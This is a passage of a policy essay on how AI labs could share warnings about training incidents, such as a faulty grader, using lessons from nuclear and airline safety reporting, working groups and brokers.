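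Even compulsory reporting has gaps. WANO requires its members to report events that meet set criteria, but Peter Prozesky, then its chief executive, said in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that some "silent" units reported nothing in a year. A reactor might have had an uneventful year, but WANO treats the silence as a reason to look into the plant's reporting habits. A central body for AI labs could likewise look into the habits of a member that reads other members' alerts but never files its own.

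### Four remedies for the invented incident

Lab A could begin by writing down what it knows. For the faulty grader, the most valuable document may be short instructions for finding the fault. Redwood Research suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what a grader receives. If the reasoning appears in 8% of all inputs, the chance that none of the 100 contains it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so reading 100 would have had at most about a 1% chance of finding it. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error would have taken a few person-hours and that building a reasonably reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it was guessing about how Anthropic organises its work.

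Documents tend to leave out the details that another lab most needs, either because the details are secret or because the writer doesn't realise that outsiders don't know them. Anthropic, for instance, removed some material from its account of the training error to protect its intellectual property. Such omissions are a serious problem when a lab relies on a document for the diagnosis, but much less of a problem for the check. A reader who runs the check and finds a fault knows what to ask about, and the document can name someone at Lab A who will answer.

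A temporary working group could take over at that point. In its alert, Lab A would ask every lab that finds the fault to nominate one engineer. If four labs reply, their engineers and one from Lab A would work together for two weeks and then disband. Lab A's staff would not need to know the other engineers beforehand, so a weak tie or a central notice could lead to a high-bandwidth tie within days.

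However, engineers who have just met may not speak frankly to competitors, and the lawyers could need more than two weeks to approve the group. Labs would therefore need a confidentiality agreement and legal approval in place before any incident. They should also avoid demanding a final diagnosis too soon. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reporting deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that investigators know the root cause, and a working group with an early deadline could have the same problem.

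Employees of rival labs have already worked together on a closely related subject. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on 3 December 2026, examines which training pressures make a model's traits more common. Four of its seven authors work at Apollo, and one each at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper shows that an outside organisation can bring employees of rival labs into one technical project, though not how much the OpenAI and Anthropic authors spoke to each other or whether either company shared incident records.

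With standing ties between matching teams, the people who check graders at each lab would already know one another's systems and vocabulary when an alert arrived. They could also compare faults that never became incidents, which is probably the best way to pass on detection skills. Premium On Safety (2013) describes how airlines that are direct competitors sometimes work together on safety problems affecting a particular type of aircraft. The equivalent for AI labs would be to match teams that use the same training tools.

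The number of ties grows quickly if labs do this for every subject. With separate ties for training, security and evaluation, six labs would need 45 ties and 12 labs would need 198. In most months there would be no incident to discuss. Labs could instead hold joint meetings, as the airlines do, and only for the teams that benefit most. If one person from each of six labs attended four three-hour meetings a year, the total would be 72 hours, compared with 720 for 15 direct ties at the rate assumed earlier. People may admit less in front of five rivals than one, but two who discover a common problem at a meeting can ask permission to continue discussing it on their own.

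Lab A could also leave much of the work to a broker, but this adds a retelling and the broker can become a bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a body receiving reports about every kind of AI risk would get an enormous number of them and be slow to analyse the important ones. A broker also can't warn labs it has no contact with. According to Lawfare, FMF membership is voluntary, and xAI is the only major frontier lab that isn't a member.

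A broker can avoid most of these problems by putting people in contact instead of explaining the incident itself. For the faulty grader, it would send the alert and the check to all its members, collect the replies and introduce the affected engineers to Lab A. It would also need an arrangement for sending urgent alerts to non-member labs. Its staff wouldn't have to understand or explain the diagnosis, so they couldn't distort it and would have more time for the next report.

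The broker could also withhold Lab A's name, which might persuade an embarrassed lab to report sooner. ASIAS removes identifying details from the combined results it shares with some foreign safety groups. With 46 airlines in the pool, this probably makes each one reasonably hard to identify. If the six FMF members tried it, each recipient would have only five possible sources, and a recent delay to one lab's model might reveal which lab it was. Lab A would also have to identify itself as soon as it joined the working group for the diagnosis, so it could stay anonymous only during the alert.
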